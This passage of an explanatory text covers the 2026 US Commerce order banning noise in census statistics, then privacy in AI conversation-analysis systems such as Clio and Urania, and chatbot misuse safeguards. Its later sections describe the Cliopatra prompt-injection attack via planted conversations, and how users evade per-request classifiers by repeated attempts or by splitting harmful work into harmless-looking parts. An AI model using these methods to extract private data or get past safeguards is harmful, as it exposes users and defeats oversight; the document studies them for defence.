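Tribal leaders also complained that reservation populations shrank in the early test files, which mattered because federal agencies use census counts to distribute money. Reservations often cross county and tract lines, so the program had no noisy count for a reservation as a whole and added up its total from many small pieces. The Bureau responded by giving the tribal areas in each state their own branch of the hierarchy, with their own counts.

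Alabama sued in March 2021 with the support of 16 other states, arguing that federal law entitled it to real block counts for drawing districts. The Bureau replied that the law also required it to keep census responses confidential. In June 2021 three federal judges refused to block the system, and Alabama later dropped the case. The Harvard team had meanwhile reported that the test data would make it impossible to draw districts of exactly equal population by the usual standard. The Bureau replied that errors in individual blocks mostly cancel out in a district made up of thousands of them. That is true of a congressional district's totals, but a council ward in a small town may contain only a few dozen blocks.

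Republican groups in Florida sued in 2025 over the noise and over the Bureau's estimates for student halls and similar places that hadn't replied. The noise can't have moved a House seat from one state to another, because the Bureau added none to the state totals.

### The order of June 2026

Department Administrative Order 216-26 took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to the statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The Department of Commerce made accuracy a "primary objective" and ranked the methods that the two agencies may use:

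- Coarsening (rounding, merging groups and giving ranges) is the preferred method for every product.
- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
- Neither agency may use noise infusion in any product.

The order sets no minimum group size, but it affects how an agency can apply one. The preferred approach is now to merge a small group into a larger one until the combined group reaches the minimum. Withholding the small group's figure, which is what most people think of as a threshold rule, is the last resort.

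The order yields to any conflicting statute, so the confidentiality law still applies. Breaking that law is a crime, as a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog points out. According to Jarosz, Lee and Dick, in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, told a meeting of statisticians in August that its reading of the law hadn't changed, and that the law covers reidentification through reconstruction. So if coarsening can't protect a table, the Bureau has to publish less, because it can't add noise.

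### What the Bureau has banned, and when

The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, and doesn't mention swapping. In August, the Census Bureau confirmed on its director's blog that it counts swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) quotes the explanation of Michael Lachanski, a deputy director, that swapping changes the values in the records that the law protects, and that academics and the Bureau itself have long classed it as noise.

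The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, a committee of 12 that clears every release, wrote the detailed rules. It updated them on 31 July. Staff may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers or test code, but not as the final protection for a published product. They may also publish from a random subsample or round figures at random. Random rounding needs approval for each product, and staff may not use it for the 2030 census.

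Random rounding is much like adding noise. If the Bureau randomly rounds a count of 6 to 5 or 10, it has in effect added −1 or 4 at random. The differences are that random rounding doesn't change the underlying records, and that users can tell from the figures that they were rounded.

The order looks forward only. The 2020 census tables stay as they are, and the Bureau may go on using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Researchers who use its records can choose other protections for papers that carry a disclaimer. The August timetable for the main products was:

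| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Trial data in mid-2027 for public comment |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | Bureau looking for an alternative to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| Job and earnings statistics built from state records | Noise stays until the Bureau renegotiates agreements that require it |
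| Most economic indicators | No change, since they already use suppression |

About a dozen states have agreements of the kind in the fifth row.

### The case for the ban

Commerce's main arguments are accuracy and trust. A department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR for *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion", even where no law required it, had undermined confidence in the figures. Bureau officials added in August that noise is hard to explain to the people who use the data. Readers can see when a figure is rounded or a cell is blank, but they can't tell from a published count of 41 that the real count was 38. Mapmakers object in particular because they must draw districts of equal population from blocks whose published populations are wrong.

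Every protection gives up some accuracy or detail, and supporters also have a point about who should decide how much, since that is a question of values. Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a Washington non-profit, argues that the Bureau long presented its choice of ε as technical when it was a decision about how much risk to accept. Michael Hawes, a Bureau statistician who chaired the August session, agreed that the balance "is inherently a policy decision".

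That argument supports letting the department tell the Bureau how much risk to take. The order instead tells the Bureau which methods to use, and Jarosz and colleagues report that at least three speakers at the session objected to this. Commerce could have told the Bureau to raise ε, or to keep block populations exact as the Bureau did in 2010. Jarosz and colleagues also report that the Bureau's officials offered anecdotes about the damage to trust but no solid research.

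The gain in accuracy is also smaller than it sounds. Rounding a county's population to the nearest five produces an average error of 1.2 people, and rounding to the nearest ten produces 2.5, compared with about two for the 2020 noise. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. The ban does help people who want exact totals for large areas, which the Bureau may be able to publish without any protection.

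### Less detail, less protection, or both

Critics argue that the order bans tools without solving the problem they were meant to address. This is the main argument of Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, posted a week after the order. APDU expects less privacy, less usable data, or both, and says that even people who criticised the 2020 methods are worried. That makes sense, because many of them wanted the Bureau to go back to swapping, which the order also rules out.

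John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting block data unusable. Bureau officials said in August that the last redistricting file without noise was for 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of adults, and block figures for only some areas.

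Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to census data processing methods threatens health policy research* (2026) reports that the Bureau simulated its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which track hiring and pay, without noise and found that it could release only 10% of the data it now publishes. One Bureau employee told NPR that the order would mean "the end of a lot of our data production". Cook and Lachanski have since insisted that the Bureau is discontinuing nothing. Both could turn out to be right, since the Bureau could keep publishing a product with most of its cells missing.

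Critics also object to the process. Commerce issued the order as an internal directive, without public comment or outside review. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked what technical evidence supported it and whether anyone consulted experts, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*

Another way to reduce the risk is to collect less data. In September the administration proposed dropping questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census and leaving out noncitizens without green cards, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked planning documents that give the order as a reason for removing the questions, and they call it a pretext. The documents may show only that officials found the order convenient. Still, the Bureau's attack on the 2010 tables recovered race and ethnicity, so dropping those questions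 would remove that risk. It would also remove the data that states use to show that their maps comply with the Voting Rights Act.

### What merging and rounding can guarantee

Merging can guarantee a minimum group size across any number of tables. Suppose an agency sorts everyone in a county into base groups by area, age band and sex, each with at least ten members, and builds every table by adding whole base groups together. Nobody can then isolate fewer than ten people, even with a solver and a thousand tables, because every figure can be calculated from the base groups' totals. The UK census offices rely on this when they publish figures only for areas made from whole output areas.

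The guarantee prevents a person from being isolated, but it doesn't always protect their answers. If all ten members of a group are poor, a table of poverty by base group reveals that each of them is poor, as in the night shift example. The guarantee also depends on every table using the same groups, because a second table with different age bands would make differencing possible again.

Using only one set of groups removes a lot of detail. A census tract has about 4,000 residents. Dividing them by 18 age bands, two sexes, seven racial groups and a Hispanic or non-Hispanic category gives 504 base groups, with an average of about eight people in each. That average is already below ten, and some groups would have hundreds of members while many would have only one or two. The agency would have to merge many of these groups, and if it merged them differently in each tract, users couldn't compare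 tracts.

Rounding offers less protection. If a reader knows everyone's answer but one, rounding to the nearest five hides the last answer unless the count is at a tipping point, such as 2 without that person's "yes" and 3 with it, since 2 rounds to 0 and 3 rounds to 5. One count in five is at such a point, so a single rounded total reveals the answer for certain 20% of the time. If ten unrelated totals include the person, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With twenty it is 99%.

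Random rounding doesn't fix this. A count of 5 stays 5, while a count of 6 becomes 10 one time in five, so a reader who sees a 10 knows the count wasn't 5. In the last chapter's terms, no ε is large enough unless δ is at least 0.2, but publishers normally want δ to be far below 1 divided by the number of people covered.

Few readers know everyone else's answers, so the real risk is lower than these figures. An agency can test a fixed set of tables with a solver, as the Bureau did for 2010, but whenever it publishes another table it has to repeat the test on all the tables together. Rounding has no equivalent of ε that an agency can add up across releases.

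Before the order, the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* listed the ability to track cumulative disclosure risk over time among its principles for choosing a method. The Bureau was then comparing ten candidates for protecting block populations, including suppression, two kinds of rounding, three kinds of swapping and synthetic data. According to Hart, the Bureau has yet to say what will replace the formal accounting of privacy loss. Officials say they will assess disclosure risk case by case for now.

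### September to December 2026

The American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about income, work, housing and other topics, was the first large product affected by the order. The Census Bureau had released the survey's one-year estimates in the first half of September in each of the three previous years, but on 4 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't yet give a date for the 2025 figures. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to resolve the delay. The signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Home Builders and the League of Women Voters.

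After the figures came out on 29 October, CTData, a Connecticut non-profit, compared a sample of the tables with small cells against the four previous years. Its report, *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), found no conclusive evidence of the feared loss of detail. This is good news for users but not necessarily for privacy, because a table that keeps all its old detail without its old protection may expose more people. The one-year tables are also the easiest case, because they leave out small places and the Bureau is introducing the new methods gradually.

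The COUNT Act, a bill in Congress whose text is on congress.wiki, would put a ban into law by ending the Bureau's use of differential privacy six months after enactment. A later Commerce Secretary could withdraw the order, but only Congress could repeal the act. According to The Census Project, people including six former Census directors had filed nearly 150,000 comments on the proposed rule for the 2030 census by mid-November.

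Neighbourhood data will be a harder test. The Bureau pools five years of survey answers to publish figures for places too small for the one-year tables. The Census State Data Centers (2026) noted that in October the Bureau had no date for the next five-year estimates or for the one-year file of individual records. On 4 December the Bureau said it was working towards releasing the five-year estimates in January 2027. Four of the five years they cover, 2021 to 2024, carry the older protections, and the first set with no such years will cover 2025 to 2029.

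## A minimum group size in the analysis of AI conversations

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, divorces and unreleased products, so chatbot companies hold records more revealing than a census form. The companies want to know what people use chatbots for, preferably without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic built Clio to do this for its chatbot, Claude, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the system in *Clio* (2024). It produces a list of topics instead of tables, and one of its privacy protections is a minimum group size rule.

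### From conversations to topics

Clio works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns.
2. Software converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and sorts answers with similar numbers into clusters.
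3. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 random answers from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model scores the description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes it if the score is below 3.

Analysts see each cluster's title, description and size. In one cluster from the 2024 results, people asked Claude to run a tabletop role-playing game.

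Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimums. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because someone planning large-scale abuse could use it to estimate how much activity would go unnoticed. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimums and the final privacy check, because the aim is to find particular accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see those results.

A staff survey reports a count or a percentage for each group that meets the minimum, but Clio reports two sentences of free text written by a model. The model could include a detail from just one conversation, and the minimum doesn't prevent this. Clio relies on the model to follow its instructions and describe only what the conversations have in common. Tamkin and colleagues say that text this rich makes it hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy or k-anonymity, the standard for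 files of individual records. Instead, they use several imperfect layers of protection, expecting that one will catch what another misses.

### Anthropic's own tests

Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. A description passes with a score of 3 if it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

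The researchers ran the scoring model on a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the short answers. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. To check the scoring model, the researchers gave it real descriptions, some with made-up private details added, and it sorted 98% of the 1,237 examples correctly.

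These are good results for ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make the system leak. But the same kind of model produced every score, so the tests could not reveal a leak that the model doesn't recognise. Tamkin and colleagues name two remaining privacy risks: several layers might miss the same detail, and a topic might reveal something about a community. They don't discuss people who plant conversations in order to learn about someone else.

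### Groups filled by an outsider

A minimum group size doesn't protect a person from other group members who pool what they know (see the first chapter). In a staff survey with a minimum of ten, nine colleagues would have to pool their answers to work out the tenth's. An outsider who targets a chatbot user can act alone by opening many accounts and holding as many conversations as the service allows.

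If the minimum is 50, a man who suspects that his neighbour has asked a chatbot about an illness can have 49 conversations with it like the one he thinks she had. The system will then describe the cluster only if the software adds her conversation to it, bringing the total to 50. He wrote the other 49, so any fact in the description that he didn't supply must have come from her. Even if there is no such fact, he learns from the existence of the description that somebody had a conversation like the one he imagined.

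With a minimum of 500, he would need 499 conversations. That takes more effort, but the cluster would still contain only one real person. Rules that require several accounts also make the attack harder, but not hard enough to rule it out. In its early use of Clio, Anthropic found and banned networks of automated spam accounts.

He can also fail if other people's conversations join the cluster, which makes the cluster's appearance much weaker evidence, or if the software puts the neighbour's conversation somewhere else.

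Statistical agencies rarely face this problem, since outsiders can't easily add households to a census or employees to a staff survey. The nearest case in the earlier chapters is the user who added himself to a group to undo its rounding, but he could add only one person.

### The Cliopatra experiments

In *CLIOPATRA* (March 2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz reported trying such an attack on their own copy of Clio, with a minimum cluster size of 50. They invented 100 chatbot users, each with an age, a sex, some symptoms and one of 47 illnesses, and had a model write a realistic medical chat for each. They mixed each chat with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and had the list of possible illnesses.

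The attacker planted 49 chats that resembled the target's. These also carried hidden instructions meant to make the models inside Clio include the target's diagnosis in the published description, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker then either searched the descriptions for the name of an illness or had another model interpret them. If this turned up nothing, the attacker guessed from the facts already known. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time.

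| Models running Clio | Targets clustered with the planted chats | Diagnoses right, including guesses | Targets for whom a simple search found a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% |
| Llama | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% |

The last column is the most worrying, even though its numbers are the lowest. When the search found a diagnosis, the diagnosis was correct every time with three of the four model families, and in all but one case with Qwen. The attacker therefore knew which answers to trust. The Claude models leaked least, probably because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for them.

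Clio's first layer failed before the attack reached the later ones. Even with the Claude models, the short answers still contained the diagnosis for 49% of the targets. The instructions at that stage mention names, places and contact details but not illnesses, so a model can follow them exactly and still leave the diagnosis in.

The attack was much less successful on larger datasets. In these tests the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. With the Claude models, the search found a diagnosis for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. With so few successes, an attacker who guessed the rest would do barely better than one who guessed every time. Clusters averaged 50 chats at every dataset size, so there were about 20 in the smallest dataset and about 2,000 in the largest, and the target's chat and the planted ones could more easily end up in different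 clusters when there were more of them.

Both diagnoses found among 100,000 chats were correct, but two cases are weak evidence that an attacker can be certain at that scale. Anthropic's own analyses are larger, with a million conversations in the 2024 paper's main study. Even so, a publisher that promises to protect everyone can't dismiss a leak because it affects only two people in 100.

Planting more chats didn't help the attacker. Raising the number of planted chats among 100,000 from 49 to 1,000 increased the share of targets that joined the planted cluster from 5% to 9% with the Claude models, but lowered it by about three percentage points with each of the other three families. The model that writes the description also reads only 50 answers from each cluster, so with 1,000 planted chats it would see the target's answer about one time in 20.

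### What the privacy checker missed

Annamalai and colleagues then ran Clio's final privacy check on the 163 clusters from which the attacker had extracted a diagnosis. The check didn't reject any of them and gave 58% the top score of 5. Using a stronger model as the checker made no difference.

The reasons the checking model gave for its scores were true. The descriptions had no names or places, age and sex are common facts, and the illnesses were generic. But the check tests whether a reader could identify someone from the description, and the attacker had already chosen a person and wanted to learn one more fact about them. This is the distinction between identification and attribute disclosure from the first chapter. The result doesn't conflict with the 98% accuracy in Anthropic's test, which came from examples with inserted details such as names and addresses.

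Anthropic could dispute that Clio promised to hide an illness with no name attached, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that Tamkin and colleagues defined privacy broadly enough to include it. Annamalai's team also ran a second test with something any company would consider secret, an access key, which is a kind of password for programs. The invented users included a key in their requests for help with software, and the attacker recovered it in 56 of 100 cases. This test was easier because the users had asked for the key to appear exactly as written.

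Human reviewers might not catch such leaks either. In another version of the attack, the published description looked like an ordinary topic but still revealed the diagnosis to the attacker. With the Claude models, only about 15% of these descriptions mentioned the target's age, sex or symptoms, compared with all of them in the plain version. The attack still succeeded for 25% of targets, compared with 26% in the plain version.

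### Laboratory conditions, sampling and access

In *Research highlight*, written soon after the attack appeared, Damien Desfontaines calls the attack a new take on an old weakness of k-anonymity and faults Anthropic for not explaining why it could do without a provable method. He also lists several reasons why the danger in practice may be smaller than the experiments suggest.

Annamalai and colleagues did not attack the live system, and for ethical reasons they used synthetic targets instead of real users. Their attacker knew the minimum cluster size and that the target's chat was in the data, and the datasets were small. They argue that privacy tests should assume a strong attacker.

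Sampling makes the attack much harder. If an analysis samples one conversation in 100, the outsider would have to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and a target who had discussed the illness only once would have only a 1% chance of being included. The experiments that varied the number of planted chats did not test this, because they always included the target's chat.

An outsider who plants conversations must also be able to see the results to learn anything. Desfontaines says that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic samples the data, presumably keeps its systems secure and, he believed, doesn't share the results publicly. But he objects that the company's privacy analysis doesn't depend on these conditions. It presents the design itself as protective, which suggests that Clio would also be safe in a more open setting.

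### Outside researchers and published clusters

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that three outside groups had designed their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups were at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers never saw the conversations, only clusters and counts, but Anthropic published the clusters and counts for anyone to download.

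Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) calls planting conversations possible but "extremely difficult". Anthropic publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the study would ask. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, end up in the same cluster and pass both automated and human review.

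These arguments are good against a stranger but weaker against someone involved in a study. The partnerships began in February, so researchers, or people they talked to, might have known the questions in advance. Anthropic considers a malicious researcher separately and concludes that they could do harm only through the study's design, which Anthropic's staff review closely. It doesn't consider a researcher who also plants conversations. Annamalai and colleagues say that wider access makes this case more likely, and that Clio's privacy now rests mainly on how impractical it is to insert enough conversations.

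Anthropic also gave the three sets of results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to identify users but couldn't identify any. This is useful evidence about what readers can learn from the published results alone. The audit didn't test planting, though, because the specialists attacked finished data.

They did link one cluster to a popular open-source program, because its description had picked up distinctive wording from the program. Anthropic says this doesn't expose any person, but it plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies so that only very widely used programs could show up this way. Higher minimums should help with that problem, but they would mostly just increase the number of conversations an outsider needs to plant.

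These studies share some of the older weaknesses of tables. As well as writing descriptions, Clio can sort conversations into fixed categories and report the percentages. Anthropic hides any category with too few users, but a reader can sometimes work out what was hidden. In its example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn a fact about an identifiable person.

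The company also argues that combining studies wouldn't help an attacker, because each study uses a new random sample from its own period. Overlap between samples is therefore rare, but someone who uses Claude every day could have different conversations in several of them. Anthropic says it would reconsider this argument if it ran several studies on the same sample or followed users over time.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack privately to Anthropic before the pilot. Anthropic questioned whether the attack was feasible but accepted that this kind of attack was a risk. It said it was looking at better filters for sensitive content and at restricting access to Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that filters will be enough, since attackers can make the leaks harder to spot.

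### Urania

Google researchers had already built Urania, an alternative that uses differential privacy (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *URANIA*). Like Clio, Urania starts by grouping similar conversations, but it adds noise when it chooses the centre of each cluster. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. A model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the cluster's description from the most common keywords alone.

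The second model never sees a conversation, so hidden instructions in a planted chat can't reach it. Planting 49 conversations doesn't defeat the mathematical guarantee, because it limits what any one conversation can change, whatever the others contain. The guarantee limits probabilities, and a large ε hardly limits them at all, so Knop and Liu (2025) go too far in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* when they say that the guarantee makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data.

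Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Urania set up to be as vulnerable as possible, with the list of illnesses as its keywords. The table shows how often a diagnosis that the attacker found in the output was correct:

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| Llama | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
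| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The noise sometimes puts an illness into the description that nobody in the cluster has, so the attacker can't trust it. But the guarantee is much weaker than this protection. With ε = 25, one conversation could in principle change the odds by a factor of 72 billion. The experiment shows that this attack became unreliable, but it doesn't show that a better one would. Peter Kairouz, one of the experiment's three authors, also helped to develop Urania, though the results at ε = 50 are unfavorable to it.

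Urania's developers tested stronger settings on a public collection of chats, and the results lost a great deal of detail. They compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio that has no noise. If the privacy losses from each stage are added up, ε ranged from 17 to 5. Urania captured 72% of the topics at an ε of 17, 46% at 14, 27% at 8 and 8% at 5. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Much of the loss of detail came from the noisy clustering, which placed some centres so badly that no conversations belonged to them.

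Models that judged the descriptions side by side preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. Liu, Cohen and colleagues suggest that common keywords lead to more focused summaries. But when a model scored the two systems separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the models were choosing between two poor summaries. Their preference also doesn't account for the topics that Urania left out.

The developers also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Both scores are close to guessing, but the attacker only studied the output and planted nothing. The score is also an average, which can stay low even if a few people are completely exposed.

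Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so someone who mentions an illness in 20 conversations has much weaker protection. Liu, Cohen and colleagues list protecting all of a person's conversations together as an open problem. Google is still working on the system, and Pravilov's (2026) conference talk, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, was partly about the difficulties of running it in practice.

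### Systems at other companies

Annamalai and colleagues also examined the published descriptions of systems that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have used to study their chatbots. All three rely on removing personal details and grouping conversations, without a formal privacy guarantee. Google's system, ATLAS, lacks one although Google researchers built Urania, which has one. The descriptions don't mention planted conversations or prompt injection as risks. Annamalai and colleagues did not attack any of the three, so their work doesn't show whether these systems would leak.

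Microsoft's system for health conversations is the most like Clio, because models write both the summaries and the names of the clusters. OpenAI's is more restrictive: its models sort each conversation into preset categories, up to 333 for each question, and the company publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Because the output contains no free text, hidden instructions can't easily get a diagnosis or an access key into it. But an outsider with 99 accounts could still bring a group with one real person up to the minimum, and the published categories might then reveal something about that person.

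## AI safeguards that judge one request at a time

Clio's minimum applies to past conversations. Chatbot companies also check requests as they arrive, because some users want help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. These checks mostly judge each exchange by its own content, much as a minimum group size rule judges each figure by the size of its own group. A user can get past them by retrying until a check makes a mistake, or by combining answers that were each rightly allowed. Only the second method resembles differencing, and it needs a different remedy from the first.

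### Refusals and classifiers

Companies build one check into the model itself through refusal training, which rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The model's response then depends on the request and the earlier conversation. If a user says that a client has authorised a break-in test, the model usually can't verify this.

The other common check is a classifier, a separate program that scores text for how likely it is to be harmful. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer. The company chooses a cut-off τ, and the rule is then:

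allow the exchange only if its score is below τ.

Lowering τ stops more harmful exchanges and also more harmless ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a recent system of this kind. The two products are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is only for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the safeguards made general access possible. Vetting, like the research centres that statistical agencies run, relies on knowing who is asking.

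Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards have two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity, using the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Then a classifier, which is also a language model, examines only the traffic that the probe picked out. Together, the two results determine whether a request is blocked. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles blocked requests.

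Anthropic weighted the classifier's training examples towards long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible. The classifier judges whole conversations, so it can consider much more than one question at a time. But a user can always start another conversation, just as a reader can always consult another table.

### What Anthropic measured

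A lot depends on these safeguards. With them switched off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts at known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for another recent model, Claude Opus 5. (The test left out some of the browser's outer defences.)

Anthropic measured recall, the share of harmful cyber exchanges in a test set that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged. Recall was so high that the test can't show further improvement. The classifiers were also triggered consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That follows for tasks that trigger the classifiers, but the hacking tests are openly about hacking, so they can't show how much more Fable helps with work that doesn't trigger them.

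Anthropic said it is "extremely difficult, though not impossible" to jailbreak these safeguards, that is, to get a harmful answer past them with a specially written prompt. It said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak it would rate as critical.

The results for refusals were more mixed. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In tests with several turns, it did about as well as Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, claude.ai, improved the results.

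Safeguards can also block harmless requests, and even a small error rate adds up because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Each day it blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic has loosened its filters for this reason. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it still blocks work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though more than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are less likely than defenders to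 have the source. This is a sensible guess about intentions, but Anthropic acknowledges that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

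A higher standard for stronger models makes sense even if the filters haven't got worse. If a model can do more damage each time a filter fails, the company can tolerate fewer failures.

### Repetition

Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer has a small chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

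1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a filter has a 0.001 chance of missing each harmful request, independently of the others, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter missed a tenth as many, the user would need ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which may take only a few more hours if software is making them.

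A company can easily overlook failure rates of this size. A classifier that misses 0.3% of harmful requests has a 5% chance of catching all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. Someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Reported rates don't always translate directly into p. In July 2026 Anthropic said that an updated classifier stopped one jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls, "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). If the classifier misses 1% of attempts at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. But a classifier may give the same verdict every time it reads the same text, and then resending a blocked request doesn't help.

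The chance may also vary from person to person. Suppose the technique never works for nine users in ten and works 1% of the time for the rest. The average is 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts each, about 10% of users will have succeeded, not the 63% that the formula gives. Users who learn from their failures could do better than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

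The closest equivalent in statistics is δ, the small chance that differential privacy's protection fails outright, which also accumulates across releases. Repetition has little in common with differencing, because it works only if at least one answer breaks the rule. A more accurate classifier therefore directly reduces the risk. Repetition also tends to be conspicuous, because if each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a user can expect about 999 failures for every success, and a company that watches accounts can notice them.

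### Composition

Harmful work can often be divided into parts that each look harmless. If a user gets help with each part separately, no single answer breaks the rule, and the harm comes only from combining the answers.

This matches the staff survey, where the totals for 12 and 11 staff both met the firm's minimum. Similarly, a classifier that judges every exchange correctly, so that p is zero, can still let through everything the user needs.

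| | Repetition | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that break the rule | At least one | None |
| What a more accurate classifier achieves | Fewer successes | Little or nothing |
| Blocked attempts along the way | Usually many | Possibly none |
| Closest case in statistics | A failure with probability δ | Differencing |

Tests of single exchanges can't detect a harmful request that has been split into harmless-looking parts, and may even hide the problem. Each part would count as harmless in a test set, so a classifier that blocked it would score a false positive. A company that tunes its filters to reduce false positives is therefore training them to let such parts through. A classifier that reads a long conversation may detect the harmful request, but only if all the parts are in that conversation.

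Assembling advice from a chatbot is only partly like differencing. The manager needed only subtraction to be certain of the newcomer's answer, while someone who assembles a chatbot's advice needs some skill, may get it wrong and may still lack equipment or materials. On the other hand, a survey firm at least knows which totals it has published, whereas a chatbot company doesn't know what else its users have read or which other chatbots they use.

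### Limits on judging meaning

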